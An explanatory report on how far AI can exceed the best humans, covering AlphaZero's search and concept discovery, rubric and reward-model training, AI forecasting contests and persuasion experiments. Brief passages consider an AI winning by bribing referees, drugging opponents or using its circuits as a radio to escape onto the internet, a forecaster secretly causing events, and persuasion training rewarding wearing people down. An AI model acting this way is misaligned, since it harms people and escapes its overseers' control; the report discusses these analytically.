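In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. According to *Learning to Play*, the game is so subtle that no scientist found good rules of thumb for programs to use, so the programs had to learn. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from records of human games. One of its neural networks suggested moves that a strong human might play, and another estimated who would win from a given position.

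A search combined the two by trying out sequences of moves and replies. In AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, the search follows at each step the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the probability that the network gives the move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of tries from that position in total, and Q is the average estimate of the positions it has led to. The constant c sets how adventurous the search is. At first, P matters most, so the search follows the network's suggestions. As the tries add up, the second term shrinks for moves that the search has already explored, and Q decides.

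AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves and using no human games. Its search usually found better moves than the network first suggested, so the training program adjusted the network's suggestions to match the search's choices. It also used the result of each game to correct the network's estimates of who was winning. Better suggestions and estimates made the next search stronger, and the cycle continued for millions of games.

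AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, while searching far fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, or 875 times as many. AlphaZero seems to have won through better judgement rather than greater speed, although the two programs ran on different hardware and AlphaZero did far more calculation for each position.

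### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, and won four of them. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players had long regarded this as a poor exchange so early in the game, because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side in return for vague influence in the centre. The move astonished the commentators, and some experts at first thought it was a mistake, but by the end of the game the stone was in just the right place.

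DeepMind later said that the proposer, the network trained on human games, had put the chance of a human playing this move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it because it scored well in the judging. If the familiar moves score poorly, the search eventually tries an unlikely one, because the bonus for an untried move grows with the number of tries from the position. In the formula above, an untried move with P = 0.0001 gets a bonus of 0.01 × c after 10,000 tries and 0.1 × c after a million.

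In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues cite move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. They add that superhuman play can come from raw computing power, from new ways of reasoning about familiar knowledge, or from knowledge that people lack. The first is an advantage of speed, and only the other two would clearly give a difference in kind. Experts' surprise at a move can't show which explanation is right.

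### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Schut and colleagues looked for such knowledge inside AlphaZero's chess network, which turns each position into long lists of numbers. They represented a concept as a vector v, a direction in the space of these numbers. At many points in a game, AlphaZero's search prefers one continuation and rejects others. The researchers compared the numbers along the preferred continuation, z<sup>+</sup>, with those along a rejected one, z<sup>−</sup>, and looked for the simplest v for which v·z<sup>+</sup> was at least as large as v·z<sup>−</sup> at every step. Such a vector should capture something that the preferred continuation has and the rejected ones lack.

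The researchers then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if seeing examples of it helped another AI program get better at similar positions faster. It was new if it contained information from AlphaZero's games that was missing from grandmasters' games. In one of the resulting positions, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn with the rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

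In the experiment, four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the ideas to them in words. The preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that the four players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

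All four improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages fit tests of about 12 to 16 puzzles, so the last player may have solved only one more than before. Practice alone could explain part of the gains. Still, some of the world's best players seem to have learned something from a machine that they had not learned from centuries of human chess. This supports Deutsch's view that people can come to understand what a superior mind understands, at least in chess. It also shows that people may not find such ideas for themselves.

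*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be detected in AlphaZero's network, although it was never trained on human games. Good play apparently leads humans and machines to some of the same ideas. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that a different network, of grandmaster strength, matches human concepts less closely in its later layers. Early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the later layers, which contribute more to the network's playing strength.

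### Checkers outside the game room

If the quality of a poem could be checked by rules, as the result of a Go game can, there would be good reason to expect an equivalent of move 37 in poetry. The table compares five kinds of output by the checks available for them.

| Output | What checks it | How soon | Cost of one check | How easily bad work passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program such as Lean | Seconds or minutes | Almost nothing | Very rarely, though the formal statement may differ from the intended one |
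| Code | Automatic tests | Seconds to hours | Very little | Sometimes, because tests miss faults |
| Change of attitude | Surveys before and after, or a choice involving money | Minutes, but months to see if it lasts | One person's time | Fairly easily, because people may give the answer they think the researcher wants |
| Poem | Readers and critics | Minutes for a rating, decades for a reputation | A reader's time and attention | Easily, because a pleasant imitation can please at first |
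| Religion | Whether people join, stay and raise their children in it | Years, then generations | Years of many people's lives | Hard to say, because wars and rulers also affect its growth |

AlphaZero's chess training took 44 million games. If an AI needed to write that many poems to learn poetry, and a person spent three minutes judging each, the judging would take 2.2 million hours, or about 1,100 years of full-time work. A company with hundreds of millions of users could perhaps collect that many ratings, but they would be hasty and come from people who mostly wanted something else. The founder of a religion can try out a sermon on many audiences, but testing whole religions this way is impossible because it would mean founding a thousand of them and waiting a century to see which did best.

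Persuasion is an intermediate case. An AI system that talks to a million people about vaccination can ask each of them afterwards what they think, and so get more feedback in a week than a doctor gets in a career. The feedback is noisy, but random errors average out over that many conversations. A consistent bias is a more serious problem. If people politely agree just to end the conversation, for example, training would reward the system for wearing them down.

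### Rubrics and artificial judges

AI companies want to train models on tasks that have no proof verifier or game result. They have usually collected many human choices between pairs of answers and trained a "reward model" to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model can then score millions of new answers without further human ratings.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) applies a version of this to creative writing. Its judge compares two pieces of writing, sets out principles and criticisms, and picks the better one. The researchers first train the judge, then use it to train a writing model. The judge can check writing quickly and with little compute, but it is imperfect, and the writing model learns whatever the judge rewards.

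A more explicit alternative is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that is often written for one particular request. A grading model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward depends on their weighted total. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first and last criteria earns 7 points out of 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary check against a known answer is a rubric with one criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that checks like exact matches and software tests work only where a correct answer exists, whereas rubrics split quality into parts that a grader can assess separately.

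*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes encouraging results. In one study, combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. In another, rubrics penalised faulty steps in mathematical arguments that happened to reach the right answer, whereas a simple right-or-wrong reward would have accepted those arguments.

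Grading by rubric works best when quality is roughly the sum of its parts. A good answer to a medical question includes the likely causes, the dangerous ones and when to see a doctor, and a rubric can list all of these. A rubric for an elegy might require concrete images, a consistent metre and a last line that changes the meaning of the first. A dull poem could meet all three criteria, and a great one might fail the second because it breaks the metre where doing so matters. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that rubrics can take a machine to the highest level of poetry, though they may still help a poor machine poet improve a great deal.

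*Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025) tried a more direct reward for creative thinking, rewarding language models for making associations between ideas. Scores rose by 8–13% across tasks. The gain was largest in storytelling and smallest in writing code, where one model got worse. But a higher score on a storytelling benchmark does not show that anyone would choose to read the stories.

### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

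A machine might not need a way to check its poetry if the skills it learns from mathematics and programming are general enough. Some skills seem to carry over between kinds of checkable puzzle. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on logic tasks improved performance on a separate group of cognition tasks by 13.3%, and training on games improved performance on algebra tasks by 21.8%. The games result is odd because the same training barely improved performance on the games themselves.

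The most informative experiment on open-ended tasks comes from Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained several copies of the same small language model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. One copy trained on competition mathematics, with a program checking its final answers, and another on ordinary chat, with a reward model scoring its replies.

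On a standard mathematics test, the original model scored 71.6%, the version with mathematical training 79.8% and the version with chat training 79.2%, although the chat version's training never included a reference answer. The gap between the two trained versions was much larger on a conversation benchmark, in which another AI model compares a system's replies with those of a reference system, with a correction for length. The original model won 4.3% of these comparisons, the mathematical version 29.9% and the chat version 61.2%.

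Training on mathematics partly carried over to conversation. Some of the gain probably came from learning to answer questions at all, since the starting model had no training as an assistant. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, didn't close the gap either, winning only 30.3%. Yin and colleagues conclude that checking for right answers doesn't reward the qualities that matter in open conversation.

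The models were very small by current standards, and larger ones may generalise better. The judges were also AI models, so a chat version trained to score well with one AI judge may have had an advantage with another. However, the gap remained when the researchers varied the reward model.

*R2-Write* (2026) compared models that reason at length before answering with versions that answer directly. Reasoning models learn this largely from problems whose answers can be checked. Long reasoning helped them on two creative-writing benchmarks, but much less than it helped in mathematics. Good writing seems to involve something that careful reasoning doesn't supply.

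Most of the evidence on social skill suggests that social training improves other abilities. *MARO* (2026) trained models through interaction with other AI agents in simulated societies and found that they got better at mathematics and at following instructions. More complex social settings helped more. These results give little reason to expect the reverse, that a model trained to excel at mathematics would also become tactful.

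Machines could still become good at open-ended tasks. The chat version did very well once it had a suitable reward, and companies can train one model on both kinds of task. Yin and colleagues also trained a model on half mathematics and half chat, and it kept the mathematical gains and most of the conversational ones. The results suggest that progress in persuasion and poetry will depend on the quality of the checkers for those tasks, and that progress in proofs won't be enough.

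### How human experts learn

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first written in 2016, describes human expertise as a combination of pattern recognition and mental simulation. An expert who recognises a situation knows at once what to expect and what to do. In an unfamiliar situation, the expert imagines how it arose and what different actions would lead to.

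Sotala gives the example of a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and strangely quiet for a fire of that size. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement that nobody had known about. He attributed the feeling to extrasensory perception, but Sotala explains it as an automatic comparison with the many fires he had seen before.

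Such intuition takes practice with good feedback. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which experience leads to good performance for weather forecasters, chess masters, mathematicians and livestock judges, but not for clinical psychologists, counsellors, court judges, stockbrokers or people who select staff. The second group includes most of the listed jobs that consist of judging other people, which doesn't look promising for a machine's chances of mastering persuasion.

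The list can also support the opposite conclusion. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists with very different views of experts, agreed that skilled intuition requires a field with stable regularities and rapid, clear feedback. If human behaviour has few regularities, a superintelligence would have little to learn from it either. But if counsellors do badly because they rarely find out what became of their clients, a system that could follow up on a million conversations might learn what they can't. Sotala notes that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until better theory made the weather more predictable. He also cites research in which a computer's personality profiles, based on people's Facebook "likes", were slightly more accurate than their friends' judgements.

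Sotala also sees room for improvement in mental simulation. According to Klein, people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. A persuader who could keep track of thirty causes might foresee an objection that a human would discover only when someone raised it. However, considering more causes doesn't always improve a prediction, and errors can accumulate from one step to the next. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason why humans should already be close to them.

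### A body, a life and something to lose

All of this treats skill as learnable from examples and feedback. Many people would object that some abilities also require lived experience. A poet who writes about burying a parent has usually done it, or dreads having to. On this view, a machine can at best rearrange what people have said about their own bodies and lives.

Sotala discusses a narrower form of this objection from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who argues, much as Kelly does, that knowledge requires slow interaction with the world. Sotala replies that records can also provide feedback. Chess players spend more time predicting the moves in published games than playing opponents, and a machine could likewise read half of an online argument, predict the next reply and check it against the real one. He admits that a program can simulate chess perfectly but can simulate people only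 as well as its current understanding of them allows, so it always needs fresh evidence from outside.

Novelists already write about things they have not experienced. Stephen Crane, who was born six years after the American Civil War ended, wrote *The Red Badge of Courage* without having seen a battle, and many readers took him for a veteran. He had learned about war from other people's accounts, but he reportedly also said that he got his sense of the rage of conflict on the football field. Although nobody had shot at him, Crane had been frightened, tired and angry, and a machine that has only read about fear lacks even those experiences.

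A poet can also check a line by their own physical reaction to it. If it makes the hair on their neck stand up, it will probably affect other people too, and this test is instant and takes no effort. A machine that feels nothing has to predict the reaction instead. In principle, a good enough prediction would work as well, and it might work better for readers who are very unlike the poet. Whether anyone can train such a predictor is an empirical question. Today's reward models mostly learn from quick choices between two answers, and few people react that strongly while making them.

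Some persuasion depends on the speaker having something to lose, which learning cannot supply. A whistleblower is convincing partly because she may lose her job, and a martyr partly because he is about to lose his life. A superintelligence that used the same words with nothing at risk would be less persuasive. Its owners could put something at risk for it, such as a large sum of money that goes to the listener if a promise turns out to be false. That might work for selling a used car, but it is harder to imagine for a faith, because early followers may want to know what the founder gave up for it.

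## How much room there is above the best humans

A machine can outperform the best humans at a task only as far as the task's headroom allows. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has none, since even a child can play it perfectly. Chess has a lot, and its long record of results lets us estimate how much.

### Measuring the gap in chess

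Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win is worth one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. If two players have ratings A and B, the first player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(B − A)/400</sup>)

Players with equal ratings have an expected score of 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. With a lead of 800, it is 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−2</sup>), or about 0.99, so the weaker player can expect about one point from 100 games, perhaps from two draws.

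The highest chess rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The best chess programs are rated around 3600 on lists where they play only one another. The two scales don't match exactly, but with a gap of that size, Carlsen would score one or two points in 100 games.

Ratings compare players with each other, not with perfect play. Suppose a player would draw one game in five against the best possible opponent and lose the rest. That opponent would score an average of 0.9 per game, which corresponds to a rating lead of 382 points, so no machine could lead this player by more. In noughts and crosses, a competent player can always force a draw, so the largest possible lead is zero.

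Chess handicaps give another estimate of how far the best humans are from perfect play. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, when computers first beat the world champion in the 1990s, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans ahead again. Programs can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns, so the best human play must be at least that far from perfect. Progress towards a three-pawn handicap has slowed only a little.

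### The argument that most tasks are not like chess

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think chess is unusual. In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the best people are already close to the limit of what is possible in many real-world tasks, because the errors they still make come mostly from chance and better thinking would not remove them.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan lists three limits on human ability: computational limits in chess, knowledge limits in medical research and intrinsic limits in writing. People lose at chess because they can't calculate enough variations, and a machine can calculate more. Medical researchers mostly lack facts about the body that only experiments can supply. It is less obvious why writing should have an intrinsic limit. There may be little room to improve a clear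 email, but it doesn't follow that nobody could improve on the best poems.

The essay predicts that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. It also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

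Narayanan and Kapoor also say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is true by construction, because any improvement in the machine also improves the team. It cites chess as a warning. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer, and he argued until at least 2017 that they beat the strongest computers playing alone. The reply says the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Measuring how far a machine could surpass humans requires comparing it with people who don't have that machine, though they may have simpler tools.

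### How chance limits a forecast

A forecaster who gives an event a probability of f gets a Brier score of (1 − f)<sup>2</sup> if it happens and f<sup>2</sup> if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose that on all the available information an event has a probability of 0.7. Someone who forecasts 0.7 can expect a score of

0.7 × 0.3<sup>2</sup> + 0.3 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

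No other forecast does better on average. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.4<sup>2</sup> + 0.3 × 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 0.22. In general, if the probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)<sup>2</sup>. The first part is the lowest expected score any forecaster can get, however skilled, and the second part comes from the forecaster's error.

So a superintelligence with the same information could improve on the 0.6 forecast's score by only 0.01. A forecaster who knew nothing and said 0.5 would score 0.25, so the person who said 0.6 had already made three quarters of the possible improvement. If most forecasting is like this, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there isn't much left to gain.

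However, the floor depends on what information the forecaster has. Suppose another forecaster has seen a reliable private poll, which is equally likely to raise the probability from 0.7 to 0.9 or lower it to 0.5. The floors for those two cases are 0.09 and 0.25, so the average is 0.17 instead of 0.21. That improvement of 0.04 is four times what the forecaster without the poll could gain by correcting a forecast of 0.6 to 0.7.

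Both forecasters can be honest and competent. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the statistician Ville Satopää explains that forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 30% chance happen 30 times in 100. The person who has seen the polls knows more than the person who says 0.7 every time, though both are calibrated.

A better model can have the same effect as a poll if it finds a pattern in data that everyone already has. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) separates aleatoric error, which comes from real randomness, from epistemic error, which comes from ignorance. It argues that much of the error that researchers call irreducible is epistemic, and that better measurements and algorithms can reduce it. Some randomness may remain, but nobody can tell how much from current forecasters' errors alone.

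*ai is not normal technology* says that humans had reached a plateau of about 40% accuracy in predicting protein shapes before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The earlier figure belongs to computer methods written by human researchers, not to unaided people, but it still shows that experts can be stuck for years far below the real limit. There may be less room for improvement in forecasting a close election, because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, while the election may depend on a scandal that hasn't happened yet.

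### AI forecasters in 2026

Until recently, the evidence on forecasting seemed to support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, called geopolitics an "algorithm-unfriendly domain", because the data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past cases are comparable. *ForecastBench* (2024) tested language models on questions about future events, whose answers could not have been in their training data. Expert human forecasters beat the best model. *Why humans are still much better than AI at forecasting the future* appeared in May 2025, shortly after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

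The gap then closed quickly. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Parity here means the institute found no statistically significant difference between the two.

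An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also took second and fifth place, with humans third and fourth, in a field of hundreds. The cup covers about four months, and its questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Entrants could update their forecasts as news came in, and those closest to the right answer for longest got the most points.

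Finishing first doesn't show how much better the winner is. Suppose a contest has fifty unrelated questions, each about an event with a 70% chance, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster would get the better Brier score only about 78% of the time. The cup uses a different scoring rule, but luck must play a large part there too, especially with hundreds of entrants. The human entrants were also not necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches.

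Other results suggest that the win was not only luck. The winning bot was also leading a separate competition for AIs. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and people noticed it because it was exceptional. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the cup, had a more ordinary return of 6% between June and September on a $100,000 portfolio of Kalshi bets.

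Much of the machines' advantage seems to come from speed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that most of these forecasters are ordinary language models with extra software that leads them through a long research process. Telling the Future says that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take its author a week, and that Preseen's system read Amharic election results for a question about Ethiopia. A team of people with enough time and the right languages could do the same, so this isn't clearly a difference in kind. The systems do have one advantage that extra time wouldn't give a person. Their developers can have them forecast the same past event again and again, using only information from before it and with no memory of how it turned out.

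Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting therefore looks less likely to hold, but it has not yet failed. AI has only reached parity, and nobody has run a large contest between the best AIs and teams of trained humans with simple tools. Their persuasion prediction is harder to check, because most experiments measure what people think and few test whether people can be persuaded to act against their own interests.

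AI forecasters also seem to be weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still consider AI worse than top human forecasters on these questions. This could matter for persuasion, because a persuader has to predict how someone would respond to different arguments.

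### How much better could forecasts get?

A 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and his colleagues gives one reason to expect little further progress. It found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football games and 6% for box office takings. If people betting real money can hardly improve on a simple formula, perhaps there is hardly anything left to predict.

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues try to keep results uncertain so that people will watch, using salary caps and rules that give weak teams the best new players. Reeves and his colleagues had considered this reply. When they looked only at games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one, the markets still had only a small advantage.

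But geopolitics appears more predictable than football. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. According to Astral Codex Ten, the prediction markets improved on that by 0.04 in sports, while professional forecasters improved on it by 0.13 on Metaculus questions. The professionals therefore scored about 0.12, so they can't improve by more than that, and the possible improvement may be much smaller because an unknown share of the 0.12 is due to chance.

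Astral Codex Ten also puts different forecasters on a rough common scale:

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Someone who says 50% to every question | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best AI model without special software | 20 |
| Combined forecast of a crowd | 25 |
| Best specialised AI forecaster | 30 |
| Professional human forecasters | 35 |
| World's best human team, in ideal conditions | 40–50 |
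| Perfect foresight | 100 |

Some of these numbers are the author's rough estimates, so the five-point gap between professional humans and the best AI doesn't contradict the finding of parity.

He then uses the size of earlier improvements to guess where the limit might be. If AI improves on the best humans by as much as prediction markets improved on statistical models, it would score 56. If it improves by as much as Samotsvety, a particularly successful team, improved on professional forecasters, it would score 65. A lead comparable to three pawns in chess would bring its score to 85.

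Even a score of 85 would be far from perfect foresight. The author estimates that if a market gave a 50% chance to an event that was going to happen, AIs with these three scores would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. If they are calibrated, that corresponds to Brier scores of about 0.23, 0.22 and 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25. These figures are more illustration than evidence, because there is no particular reason to expect the next advance to be the same size as an earlier one. The author thinks it about 70% likely that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

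A little headroom can still be worth a lot. If a market's odds imply a 50% chance of an event and a bettor knows the real chance is 54%, each dollar bet on it earns eight cents on average. After 1,000 independent bets of this kind, the bettor would have an over 99% chance of being ahead.

### Rich domains and unpredictable minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who warns about superintelligence, thinks people greatly underestimate how much room there is above human ability. He calls a domain "rich", relative to human intelligence, if it has too many irregular possibilities for people to find all the best strategies and its known rules don't let them prove that a particular outcome is out of reach. He thinks almost all real problems are rich, because most things in the world affect many others.

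His example is a game of chess in the real world, where a player can do more than make legal moves on the board. The player could choose moves that are likely to fool this particular opponent, or could annoy the opponent, offer them sweets to lose, drug them, shoot them, switch the pieces while nobody is looking or bribe the referees. A machine might even use its own circuits as a radio to reach the internet and get help from outside.

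Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a mind as cognitively uncontainable if people can't foresee all the strategies it might use. Weaker chess players can't always predict Deep Blue's next move, because if they could, they could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making that move. In the strong form, people wouldn't recognise the mind's strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century might understand cooling a house with river water, but they couldn't tell from a sketch that an air conditioner would cool it, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. Yudkowsky suggests assuming at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable, unless its options are as narrow as reporting which mathematical statements have proofs.

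An eleventh-century expert might reasonably have thought that cooling a house with river water was close to the best anyone could do. Nobody then could have measured how much room for improvement remained, because better methods, such as the air conditioner, depended on facts that no one knew. Present-day estimates of the room above the best humans, including those for forecasting, could be wrong in the same way.

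Unpredictability alone, however, is poor evidence of room above the best humans. A chess player who chooses moves by rolling dice is hard to predict but easy to beat. Arbital acknowledges that an AI can surprise people because it searches in unfamiliar places, even if it is less competent than they are. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can also be unpredictable, since several opening moves are equally good, but an opponent who makes no mistakes will still draw.

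The number of possibilities doesn't show how much better than the best humans a superintelligence could be either. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps. The heaps can be any size, so the number of positions is unlimited, but a mathematician published a simple rule for perfect play in 1901. A superintelligence couldn't play better than a person who follows that rule. Similarly, the 10<sup>400</sup> possible poems of 100 words leave plenty of room for much better poems, but the number isn't evidence that such poems exist.

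Real-world chess also changes the task, because a player can win by bribing the referee without playing better chess. Similarly, a forecaster could become more accurate by secretly causing the events it predicted, and a poet could win a prize by blackmailing the judges. Someone worried about safety is right to include such strategies, since a dangerous machine could use them, but they aren't evidence of how much better a forecast or a poem could be. People can also act outside the rules of a game. An essay on the blog Windows on Theory argues that a conflict between humans and AI would differ from chess because humans could use all the tools they have.

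### Where to expect headroom

The surest sign that there is room to improve on the best humans at a task is that people fail at it because they can't keep enough in mind or work through enough steps. One can test for this by giving them more time, a notebook or a simple program. If their results improve a lot, there is room above what they can do unaided, and a machine may be able to go further still. Such help greatly improves people's results at chess but makes little difference at noughts and crosses.

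The room above the best humans also depends on how much chance affects whether a good decision leads to a good result. A correct proof stays correct, but even an excellent forecast of a coin toss is wrong half the time. Where chance is important, some of the missing information may already exist, and a machine can collect it even from a thousand documents in forty languages. Information that depends on small, fast-growing disturbances may be out of reach for everyone. This happens in the atmosphere, where weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times.

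Large differences among experts are another good sign of room for improvement. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, the best forecasters, predicting 300 days ahead, distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. If selection and practice can produce that much improvement, ordinary forecasters were not at the limit. When all experts perform equally well, that is weaker evidence that they have reached the limit, because they may all be using the same inadequate method, as protein researchers apparently were before AlphaFold.

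Superintelligence may have room to be more persuasive than the best humans, because a human speaker can't consider every possible reply, and much of what would help, such as the listener's past conversations and particular worries, may already be on record. But the listener's mood that day adds chance, and the size of the audience limits how many people anyone can persuade. If a good human canvasser already persuades 60 out of 100 people to donate, even a perfect one could persuade only 40 more. If the human persuades two, a perfect canvasser might be able to persuade many of the other 98, or it might be impossible to persuade any of them.

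## Persuasion measured against expert humans

In written conversation, AI systems are already more persuasive than the champion debaters and professional fundraisers researchers have tested them against. So those people were not as persuasive as it is possible to be. But the AI systems wrote far more and far faster, so this result alone doesn't show that they have a new kind of skill.

### Persuasion and its relatives

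*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Coercion differs by using "irresistible incentives", such as a threat of violence.

Persuasion is either rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways that damage a person's ability to decide. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief. Suppose a landlord wants a tenant to leave. Showing the tenant cheaper flats nearby is rational persuasion. Playing on his fear of living alone is manipulation, inventing a demolition order is deception, and threatening him with violence is coercion.

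*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that some authors reserve "persuasion" for rational influence. This report uses the word for both rational and non-rational influence, because the experiments measure whether people changed their minds and mostly don't show how.

The two kinds are also hard to separate in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says it is not obvious whether someone who offers false reasons is still persuading rationally. This matters for AI, which persuades mostly by making factual claims, some of them wrong.

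*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how well it succeeded. The study involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in some conversations, and in others gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

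### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. Each participant rates their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed policy, from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigns the participant to a persuasive conversation about the statement or to a control conversation about something unrelated.
3. The participant rates the statement again.
4. The researchers compare the average ratings of the two groups.

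Suppose both groups start at 50, and the persuasion group ends at 65 and the control group at 51. The effect is then 14 percentage points (pp), where one point is one unit on the scale. The control group shows how much ratings drift when nobody argues for the policy. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in other ways, such as age and stubbornness.

A control conversation doesn't remove every error. People who have just heard ten minutes of argument for a policy can guess which answer the researcher hopes for and may give it to be polite, but a control group that chatted about recycling has no such clue. Comparing two persuaders largely avoids this problem because both groups have heard an argument, so the difference between a human and an AI is more trustworthy than the total effect of either.

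### The large trials of 2025

Two large studies of AI persuasion appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Science* study, reports experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for one model and 52% for another.

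The researchers gave the models eight strategies. The best was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that political campaigners regard highly, "deep canvassing" and appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

Personalisation also mattered less than many people had feared. In the *Science* study, giving the model information about the listener added only 0.4 points on average, although *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* says that most scholars accept the power of microtargeting (tailoring messages to an individual or group).

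The researchers also built a checker for persuasion, a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's attitude. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This raised the effect of openly available models by 2.3 points and made one small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as a much larger commercial system. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

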